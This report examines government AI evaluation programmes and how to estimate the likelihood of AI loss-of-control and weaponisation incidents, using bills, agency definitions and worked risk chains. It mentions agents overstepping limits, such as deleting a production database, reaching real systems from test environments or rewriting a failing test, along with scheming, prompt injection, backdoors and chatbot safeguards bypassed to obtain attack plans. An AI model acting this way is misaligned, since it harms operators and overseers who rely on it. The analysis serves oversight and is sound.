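# Government evaluation programmes that estimate the likelihood of AI loss-of-control and weaponisation incidents

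## What is such a programme asked to estimate?

Government AI evaluation programmes test AI systems and report the results to officials, to the companies that build the systems, or to the public. They concentrate on frontier systems, the most capable of their time. A frontier system consists of a model and the tools and protections it runs with. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic adjusts by training on data until the model can write text and computer code. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, these systems went from generating text to working as agents over five years. An agent carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line, and can complete tasks that would take a person hours, days or even weeks.

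Loss of control means that an AI agent acts outside the limits its operators set or in ways they did not intend. It ranges from a minor breach to a situation that nobody can reverse. Weaponisation means that a hostile state, group or person uses an AI system to cause serious harm, for instance through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers rely on safeguards to prevent weaponisation, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who holds an account.

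Testers measure capability, which is what a system can do when given a task and good tools. They also measure propensity, which is how often the system does something unasked under stated conditions. They try to break its safeguards, and they run trials of uplift, which is how much the system raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task above what it would be with other available tools. The usual unit is the run, which is one attempt by an agent at one task from start to finish, and testers report many results as a share of runs.

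In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) does this work. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because, according to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI). "SI" in official American papers from late 2026 therefore does not necessarily mean anything superhuman.

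A proposed American law would have a government programme collect data on the likelihood of AI loss-of-control and weaponisation incidents. Such a likelihood is a claim about what will happen outside a test, so it differs from the share of test runs that produce an incident.

### The mandate in S. 2938

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the U.S. Senate. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* reports that Hawley's stated aim was to better inform Congress and the public about potential risks. The bill is a proposal, but *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on "their AI bill".

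The bill covers any system whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to do that many. The threshold measures only the amount of computation used in training, which is at best a rough guide to what the finished system can do and doesn't indicate what tools it has or how many people use it. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it by a joint resolution enacted into law.

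Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and provide material on request, and could not release a covered system unless they did. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the programme's results, and then update it at least once a year. If the programme opened on the last permitted day, it would have had 270 days for testing when the first plan was due. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

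The central duty is to offer standardised and classified testing to collect "data on the likelihood of adverse AI incidents for a given advanced AI system". Read narrowly, this requires data but not a stated probability, so a department could argue that it had complied by handing over tables of test results. But under other clauses, the plan must evaluate the potential for tested systems to exceed human oversight and to pose existential risks to humanity, which seems hard to do usefully without some view of how probable those outcomes are.

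An "adverse AI incident" is one that involves any of six things:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- "a risk of weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets;
- scheming behaviour, meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its true capabilities;
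- an attempt at any of these.

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario has seven parts. To show how wide the definition is, the table gives an example of the most trivial event that would fit each part. The examples do not come from the bill.

| The system... | A trivial event that fits |
|---|---|
| (A) behaves contrary to its instructions or programming | A user asks for three sentences and gets four |
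| (B) deviates from rules its designers or operators established | A shop's chatbot discusses politics against the shop's rules |
| (C) alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation | A coding agent raises its own time limit |
| (D) operates beyond the intended scope | An agent tidies a folder nobody mentioned |
| (E) pursues goals other than the intended ones | An agent rewrites a failing test so that the test passes |
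| (F) subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | An agent switches off a log that slows it down |
| (G) otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | None |

Part (A) is close to certain for any system in wide use. A system that handles a million requests a day and ignores an instruction once in every 10,000 requests would produce a hundred loss-of-control scenarios daily. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from open sources, says that a chatbot getting round a guardrail is already technically a loss-of-control event. More damaging examples are also easy to find. In May 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, a software company, hit mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database along with its backups, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* The same article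 cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one damaging incident involving an agent. The survey probably mixes ordinary faults with disobedience, but even a fraction of 65% would be enough to show that incidents of this kind happen.

If "harmful to humanity" in part (G) means harmful to some people, it adds little to the parts before it. If it means harmful to humanity as a whole, nobody has observed a case, so counting past events cannot give its frequency.

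The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" joins seven parts with "or", so the scenario is at least as likely as its most likely part. Its likelihood is therefore about 100% for every frontier system. That figure would be correct, but Congress could learn nothing from it because it would be the same for a careful developer's system and a reckless one's. There is still a case for a broad definition in a programme that collects data, since small deviations may be early signs of large ones. But the programme would have to report the parts separately and grade each by severity for a likelihood to be meaningful.

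The weaponisation heading has a different fault because it counts "a risk of weaponization" as an incident. The programme would then be estimating the likelihood of a risk, which already includes a likelihood. Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that terrorists can make no use of a given system, and a 50% chance that they have a 2% chance a year of using it to cause serious harm. The probability of weaponisation within a year is then 1%, but the probability that a risk exists is 50%. An analyst who doubts that any system's risk is ever exactly zero would have to answer 100%. A member of Congress who took the 50% for the chance of an attack would overestimate it by a factor of fifty. The wording in the sponsors' own memo, as Axios quoted it, is better because "weaponization by adversaries" is an event, which can have a probability.

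"A threat" to infrastructure raises the same difficulty. The erosion of civil liberties and labour markets raises another, because it happens gradually rather than on a particular date and usually has many causes besides one AI system.

### Narrower definitions

Bodies that record AI incidents mostly require harm, or something close to it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database counts an alleged "harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's framework for incident reporting is similar. A harmless error, such as writing four sentences when asked for three, would not qualify.

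In October 2026 three American agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices and a definition aimed specifically at loss of control. The practices are for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, including, as The Vanguard USA notes, unreleased agents running with reduced safeguards. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to set a task's scope or ensure human oversight. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the fullest account, lists some of the agencies' examples, including unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised messages to outsiders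 and unauthorised manipulation of physical machinery.

Each of the two adjectives excludes a large class of events. "Significant" excludes the trivial disobedience that makes up most of what part (A) of the bill covers, although whoever does the counting must judge what is significant. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. The agencies therefore treat an action as instructed, and don't count it as a control incident, if it results from commands that an outsider hid in a web page (a prompt injection) or from a hidden trigger that someone planted in the model beforehand (a backdoor). They also put near-misses, events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident, in a separate category, whereas the Senate bill puts risks and incidents in the same one.

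Excluding prompt injection and backdoors helps with estimation. Testers can try to measure how often an agent oversteps unprompted, but how often an attacker will plant commands for it depends on the attacker, and a rate that combined the two would move when either changed. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security executive, counts the exclusion as a blind spot. That is a fair criticism from the standpoint of a company trying to protect itself, since stolen data harms it whoever gave the order. A programme with the bill's mandate would need both rates, estimated separately.

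The agencies' definition still says nothing of scale. An unauthorised purchase and a national blackout could both be control incidents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, tried to supply the missing grades. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then placed each scenario by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and drew three degrees:

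- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded Loss of Control covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict Loss of Control covers maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios fell under Bounded and four under Strict. Because none fell under Deviation, the team argued that Deviation should not count as loss of control. Their examples of Deviation are a coding agent that deleted a database despite an instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that bought goods when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

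The line between Deviation and Bounded lies at about $1.4 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion, so any boundary below that would also have fitted the literature. The two axes are not fully independent, because the team used the same economic estimate for both. They describe none of their boundaries as exact. Even so, two analysts could apply a dollar threshold and agree on the result, which is harder with a criterion such as "harmful to humanity".

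The International AI Safety Report of 2026 also sets a high threshold for loss of control. Its definition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

How much hangs on the choice shows when the same events go through each test.

| Event | S. 2938 | NIST, NSA and CISA | Apollo Research |
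|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot ignores a request about length | Loss of control | Not an incident | Deviation at most |
| Agent buys something without consent | Loss of control | Incident, if significant | Deviation |
| Agent leaks files on an attacker's hidden command | Loss of control | Not an incident | Depends on the damage |
| AI system locks staff out of critical infrastructure; recovery is slow and very costly | Loss of control | Incident | Bounded |
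| Uninstructed AI actions end in human extinction | Loss of control | Incident | Strict |

In late 2025, Stix and colleagues knew of no real event that had reached the Bounded degree, so by their definition there were no recorded losses of control. The Senate bill's definition covered too many events to count.

### Five things a probability must specify

An estimate needs more than a definition of the event. "The likelihood of loss of control for this system is 3%" has no meaning until the speaker has specified five things.

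An estimate has to specify the event and its severity, for the reasons above. It also has to specify the system, including its tools and safeguards, because the same model poses a different risk if it is given a command line or its filters are turned off. The bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", which leaves open whether a developer who adds a filter has made a new system that needs a new estimate.

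An estimate also needs to specify exposure, the quantity over which incidents are counted, which may be runs, users or years of deployment. It needs to state the period as well, because ten thousand runs can take an afternoon or a year, and over a year attackers learn, developers patch the system and users find new uses for it. An estimate made for the spring may be wrong by the autumn, even at the same exposure.

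Finally, an estimate depends on the conditions it assumes. Most test results are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one event given that another has happened, even if they aren't labelled that way. S. 2938 requires testing by red teams, groups who play the attacker, with skills comparable to those of sophisticated malicious actors. If a red team gets past the safeguards in 30 of 100 tries, that is evidence about what happens once a skilled attacker attacks the system, but it doesn't show how likely such an attacker is to try.

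Of the five, the bill's phrase names the system and, loosely, the event. It gives no unit of exposure, no period and no conditions.

Exposure is the easiest to overlook and can change a figure the most, as a real count shows. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems from third-party test environments, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. If each case is treated as one run, the incident rate p is 3/141,000, which is about 0.002%, or one run in 47,000. If runs are independent, the chance that N runs pass without an incident is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

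| Runs (N) | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 2.1 | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 21 | over 99.999% |

The models, their safeguards and the test environments are the same in every row. A developer who tells Congress that the chance of an incident is 0.002% and a critic who calls an incident practically certain can both be right if the developer means a single run and the critic means a million runs.

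The table assumes that runs are independent, and in this case there is good reason to doubt that. Irregular, a firm that supplies test environments, later traced its customers' public disclosures to one underlying issue in one evaluation scenario. Runs that share a fault tend to go wrong together. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives limits that apply when runs may be linked. The chance of at least one incident lies between the chance for a single run and that chance multiplied by the number of runs, capped at 100%. For 10,000 runs, the range is from 0.002%, if an incident in one run always means an incident in every run, to 21%, if no two runs ever both have an incident. The table's 19% is near the top of that range.

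Exposure also builds up within a run. An agent that fails at a task usually tries again, and Bouke treats each attempt as a new chance for it to leave its permitted scope, finish properly or stop safely. Suppose an agent never stops on its own and has a 1% chance of finishing and a 1% chance of escaping its limits at each attempt. If its operator allows ten attempts, it escapes in about 9% of runs. With a hundred attempts the figure is 43%, and with no limit it is 50%, because every run eventually ends one way or the other and the two are equally likely. If a test result gives "9% of runs" without the limit of ten attempts, nobody can apply it to an operator who allows a hundred.

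Evaluators rarely record enough to make the conversion. Bouke audited 102 safety evaluations of agents published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 79 of them, the evaluators grouped runs that used up their allowance with runs that failed. None of the 102 evaluations reported everything needed to estimate the whole process.

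## Which governments test frontier AI, and do they report probabilities?

The United States and Britain both have standing bodies that test frontier systems. The European Union requires developers to assess their own most capable models and lets the European Commission check them, and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai tests models against its own framework. These bodies report results as success rates, task lengths, thresholds or ratings in words. None of the results described below is a probability that a named system will cause an incident in the real world.

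The answer "none" is based on the main results of the best-known programmes, which is far from an exhaustive search. A probability estimate could exist in a minor technical document or in secret work, since the American government classifies its main cyber tests and CAISSI no longer publishes its findings.

### CAISSI

CAISI began under President Biden, when leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST, CAISI's parent institute, access to major new models before and after release. According to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every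 frontier company.

The centre kept its testing role when it lost the word "safety" from its name in June 2025. The US Commerce Department made it industry's main point of contact for government testing and told it to look for vulnerabilities in both American and foreign systems. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also submit models before release, so its testers could check for cyberattack vulnerabilities, military misuse and other national-security flaws. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that the department later removed the announcement from its website.

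Congress has never formally authorised the centre. It therefore cannot make a developer hand over an unreleased model, and an administration can rename it, redirect it or stop it publishing without a change in the law. Its budget is $10 million a year, which ABC News says is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, receives. That implies roughly $80 million for AISI.

CAISI has also lost two directors. Collin Burns left in April 2026, within days of his appointment. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director. In early November the centre still had no permanent head. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to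 White House*, the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

The centre stopped publishing in June 2026. Administration officials told it to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to two White House officials on 30 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). More than four months later, the Associated Press reported that the centre had still not resumed them.

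In a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, CAISSI and AISI found that its guardrails do "not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, quoted this finding in an August letter to the Commerce Department. It is useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model's safeguards, but it does not show how often the model's attempts succeed.

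### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order that led to the pause, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up two things in consultation with other agencies.

US agencies had to produce a classified set of benchmarks, which are fixed tasks for comparing systems, to assess how capable AI models are at cyber operations. They also had to choose a threshold on those benchmarks. The director of the NSA decides which models have crossed it and become "covered frontier models". The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

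The other is a voluntary arrangement for early access. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. That date need not be the public release date. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or approval.

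Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that the White House had completed the voluntary framework on time and that talks about next steps were under way. A Congressional Research Service briefing says the framework could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The same briefing mentions that the administration has also used compulsion, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

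The order is also limited as a source of likelihoods because its benchmarks cover only cyber capability. They are relevant to cyber weaponisation but not to biological or chemical weapons. They are only indirectly relevant to loss of control, because they measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do.

The result is also only a yes or a no, so it doesn't distinguish between models on the same side of the threshold. With a hypothetical threshold of 70 points out of 100, models scoring 71 and 99 would both fall inside the category, although the likelihood of their being used in a serious attack presumably differs a good deal between them.

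### Other American tests and risk judgements

S. 2938 would put its evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, which already runs a different kind of testing platform. In April 2026, the department's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed, described in FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Utilities, grid operators and their suppliers upload a model and attack it. The testbed measures how vulnerable the model is to manipulation and to leaking information, and how much more robust one model is than another.

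A utility choosing between two models needs to know that margin in robustness, but the margin does not give the likelihood of an incident, because the more robust model may still fail often. All the tests are attacks, so the programme in the bill would also need tests for agents that overstep their limits without being attacked.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, has tested for weaponisation more directly. At the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, it ran covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and published the findings on 18 November. It didn't tell the developers, so they could not prepare, and it needed no agreement with them because the products were publicly available. It tested each chatbot once. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, all four showed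 some resistance, but the tester got past each one's safeguards and obtained an attack plan in under 12 hours. Outside experts then judged the plans viable.

The safeguards failed in all four of the GAO's tests, but their failure rate could still be below 100%. Each chatbot was tested only once, and safeguards that fail in just one attempt out of twenty would still produce that result 5% of the time. If all four chatbots shared the same failure rate and the tests were independent, the chance of four failures in a row would be that rate to the fourth power, which is below 5% for any rate under about 47%. The tests are therefore good evidence that the safeguards failed more than rarely against this kind of tester, but they fit a failure rate anywhere from about a half to one.

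The results also apply to products as they were months earlier. In Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, an OpenAI spokesperson says that the GAO tested an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since made considerable safety improvements. That may be right, but the GAO would have to repeat its tests to confirm it.

The GAO concluded that its testers could have caused grave harm if they had been malicious and had carried out the plans. Hassan went further and said that, unless Congress acts, it is "a question of when — not if" someone will use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. Taken literally, his statement implies a probability of 100% over an unlimited period.

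American agencies have also given a judgement in words. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on frontier models and cryptography, the methods that keep digital communications secret. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies concluded that the advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. That wording is consistent with an immediate threat to a few systems or a widespread threat a year away. The statement doesn't identify the cryptography affected, so outsiders can't narrow the meaning.

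The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology may produce a fuller assessment. In October 2026 Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed to commission a report from the council. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity, "model control and accountability" and other concerns. In early November the White House still described the report as commissioned, and there was no sign of a published version by early December.

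The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The report would therefore be due around February 2027. Neither brief, as described in the press, calls for numerical likelihoods.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories of a voluntary safety accord made with Trump in September. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Part of the aim is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is close to the agencies' definition of a control incident. The auditors could gather useful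 data on such access, but the published milestones don't commit the companies to estimating how often it will happen.

### Bills before Congress

Several proposals would give American testing a firmer legal basis. They differ in who would do the testing and what Congress would learn from it.

| Proposal | Stage | Main tester | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Introduced in September 2025 | Department of Energy | Mandatory testing, with data on the likelihood of incidents |
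| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 10 November 2026 | NSA | Mandatory review of dangerous capabilities before release |
| Bill to put CAISSI into law | Approved by the House Science Committee in June 2026 | CAISSI | A legal footing and $20 million a year for 2027–2032 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISSI | A legal footing, $100 million a year for 2027–2029, and incident reports from large developers |

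Only S. 2938 calls for likelihood estimates. If it does not become law before the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would make the executive order's voluntary 30-day period mandatory. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

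The reviews would look for capabilities that enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would lead to recommendations, which the NSA could write without estimating how likely an attack is. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations cannot replace government testing because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. Clearances also matter for estimating likelihoods, since much of what a government knows about the intentions of hostile groups is secret.

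US lawmakers have not settled how much to spend on testing. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte called the $20 million in his bill "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He conceded that nobody could yet know how much the centre needs. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

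The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Representative Lori Trahan, contains the larger sum. Its most useful provision for estimating likelihoods may be the requirement that large frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the government. Those reports would provide a count of incidents, but not the exposure data needed to calculate a rate.

### Britain, the European Union and China

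Britain set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory power over developers, so, like CAISI, it relies on them to share models voluntarily before release. Its staff test whether systems can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how well safeguards withstand attack, and whether agents can act on their own in ways that would make them hard to control.

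AISI mostly publishes the share of tasks a system completes, the length of task it can manage (measured by the time a skilled person would need), and how much effort its experts put into getting past the safeguards. In October 2026 it also issued technical guidance on gaps that appear as developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

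The European Union comes closest to asking for a probability, but it asks the developers. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

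Providers can show that they comply through a voluntary code of practice from 2025, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The four risks that every signatory must consider are loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The code is therefore similar in scope to the Senate bill, but it doesn't require numerical estimates. Providers may express an estimate in figures, words or both, so they could write "unlikely" instead of giving a percentage. They send their full assessment to the Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. The Commission could already have a numerical estimate for a named system, but it would be the developer's own figure until the Commission checked it.

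In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework in 2025 with Concordia AI, a consultancy. The framework sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers must not allow and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Testers place each model in a green, yellow or red zone for each kind of risk. These zones give more detail than the American order's yes or no, but they are still based on thresholds rather than probabilities.

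Testing bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, have also worked together in an international network since 2024. In joint exercises, several teams test the same models and compare their methods. This can show how much a result depends on who ran the test, which anyone using the result to estimate a probability needs to know.

### What the published results leave out

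Each form of result lacks something different.

| Form of result | Example | What a probability would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Four viable plans in four GAO tests | How many people try, and how many could carry out a plan |
| Task length | AISI's measurements of agents | How often agents do tasks of that length, and how often these end in harm |
| Comparison of systems | The margin between two models in the Energy Department's testbed | How often either model fails in use |
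| Threshold | "Covered frontier model"; the Shanghai zones | The chance of an incident on each side of the line |
| Rating in words | No "immediate and widespread threat" | A number, a period and a definition of the threat |

Officials can often act without probability estimates. A utility needs to know only which of two models is harder to attack, and the NSA can ask for early access to a model without estimating the chance that terrorists will use it. Using a threshold also avoids presenting a guess as a measurement, which is a danger when the evidence is thin.

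Whoever sets a threshold has already made a rough judgement of likelihood. They must think that the extra risk of serious harm from systems above it justifies the burden of treating them differently. If they don't state this judgement, nobody can check it against later events, and it can hide disagreement. One official might believe that a covered model brings a 1% chance of a serious attack each year, while another believes that the chance is 20%. They could agree on the threshold and still differ twentyfold on the expected damage, and therefore on how much to spend to prevent it.

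## How is the probability of an incident put together from separate measurements?

Engineers estimate the probability of an incident with a risk model, an explicit chain of steps leading to the incident, with a probability or a rate for each step. A risk model can give an estimate for an event that nobody has seen, provided that somebody has measured the steps before it or can sensibly judge them. It can also help two officials who put the yearly chance of a serious attack at 1% and at 20%. By comparing their estimates for each step, they can find where they disagree, which may be on only one step.

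### Trees and rates

Engineers draw the steps as trees. An event tree starts from one event and branches forward into everything that could follow, while a fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works back to the circumstances that could produce it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, describe both as ways to select a manageable set from what may be billions of possible sequences.

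Suppose an agent tries to reach computers its operator has put off limits. The event tree branches first on whether the agent reaches them, and then on whether anybody stops it before it does serious damage. A fault tree can break down the second branch. The operator fails to stop the agent if the monitoring software misses it, or if the software raises an alarm and the staff respond too late. If the software misses 3% of cases and the staff respond too late to 2% of alarms, the operator fails in 3% of cases plus 2% of the other 97%, which is about 5%.

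Analysts multiply the probabilities of the steps when an incident requires all of them, with each probability conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If any one of several failures would be enough to cause the incident, they calculate the probability that none of them happens and subtract it from 1.

A chain that begins with a count, such as the number of runs in a year, ends in a rate, the average number of incidents a year. A rate can be greater than 1, so it has to be converted into a probability. If incidents happen independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−rate). This is what 1 − (1 − p)^N, the earlier formula for N runs, becomes when N is very large and p very small. At low rates the probability is almost equal to the rate, so a rate of 0.01 a year means a chance of just under 1%. At higher rates the probability is well below the rate, because some years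 have several incidents and others have none.

### A chain for loss of control

The inputs in this table are invented and do not describe a real system. In the incident, an agent reaches computers it is not allowed to access and does serious damage there before anyone stops it.

| Step | Invented input | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Agents carry out runs | 20 million a year | 20 million runs |
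| An agent tries to reach forbidden computers | 1 in 100,000 runs | 200 attempts |
| The attempt succeeds | 5% of attempts | 10 successes |
| Nobody stops the agent in time | 5% of successes | 0.5 incidents |

At 0.5 incidents a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. About 61% of years would have no incidents, 30% exactly one, and 9% two or more.

The four inputs have to come from different sources. The first is the number of runs, which only the developer or operator can count. The second is a propensity, the third depends largely on capability, and the fourth depends on the operator's monitoring and staff as much as on the AI system. A government that only tested models could not directly measure the first or the fourth.

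Now suppose that the number of runs is known, but that each of the other three inputs has a 90% chance of lying between a tenth of its stated value and ten times that value. This much uncertainty is plausible for behaviour as rare as 1 run in 100,000. Suppose also that the errors are independent and lognormal, so that an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor.

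When inputs are multiplied, their errors add on a logarithmic scale. Each of the three inputs has a 90% range of a factor of ten either way, or ±1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined range is ±√3, or about ±1.73, rather than ±3. This is a factor of 54 either way. The rate therefore runs from 0.009 to 27 incidents a year, and the chance of at least one incident in a year runs from about 1% to near certainty.

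Better measurement of a single input barely helps.

| What is known about the three inputs | Incidents a year (90% range) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Each within a factor of ten | 0.009 to 27 | 1% to near certainty |
| One exactly, two within a factor of ten | 0.02 to 13 | 2% to near certainty |
| Two exactly, one within a factor of ten | 0.05 to 5 | 5% to 99% |
| Each within a factor of two | 0.15 to 1.7 | 14% to 81% |

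A perfect test of how often agents attempt this would raise the lower end of the range from 1% to 2%. Moderate improvements to all three inputs would narrow the range far more, so a programme has reason to spread its effort across all three instead of perfecting the tests it already has.

An official who wanted one figure could average the chance over the whole distribution and get about 48%. That is a legitimate summary of belief, but it hides the uncertainty about the inputs, because an analyst who knew every input precisely could report the same figure. The rate is even harder to summarise. Its median is 0.5 incidents a year, but its mean is about 7.5 (after capping the two probabilities at 100%), because a few very bad possibilities dominate the average. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean, which depends mostly on the part of the distribution that the evidence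 covers worst.

### A chain for weaponisation

An estimate of weaponisation risk combines the number of groups that try, how often they try, how often they succeed, and how much harm a success does. It has to be calculated twice, once with the AI system and once with only the other tools available, because some attackers would succeed without the AI system.

| | Without the system | With the system |
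|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group a year | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 2% | 8.6% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Expected damage a year | $20 million | $135 million |

An uplift trial could find that the system doubles an attacker's chance of success, from 1% to 2%. If nothing else in the chain changed, this would raise the rate only from 0.02 to 0.04. The rest of the rise comes from more groups trying, and trying more often. Trials with volunteers can't measure either of these increases, because they depend on the adversaries' choices.

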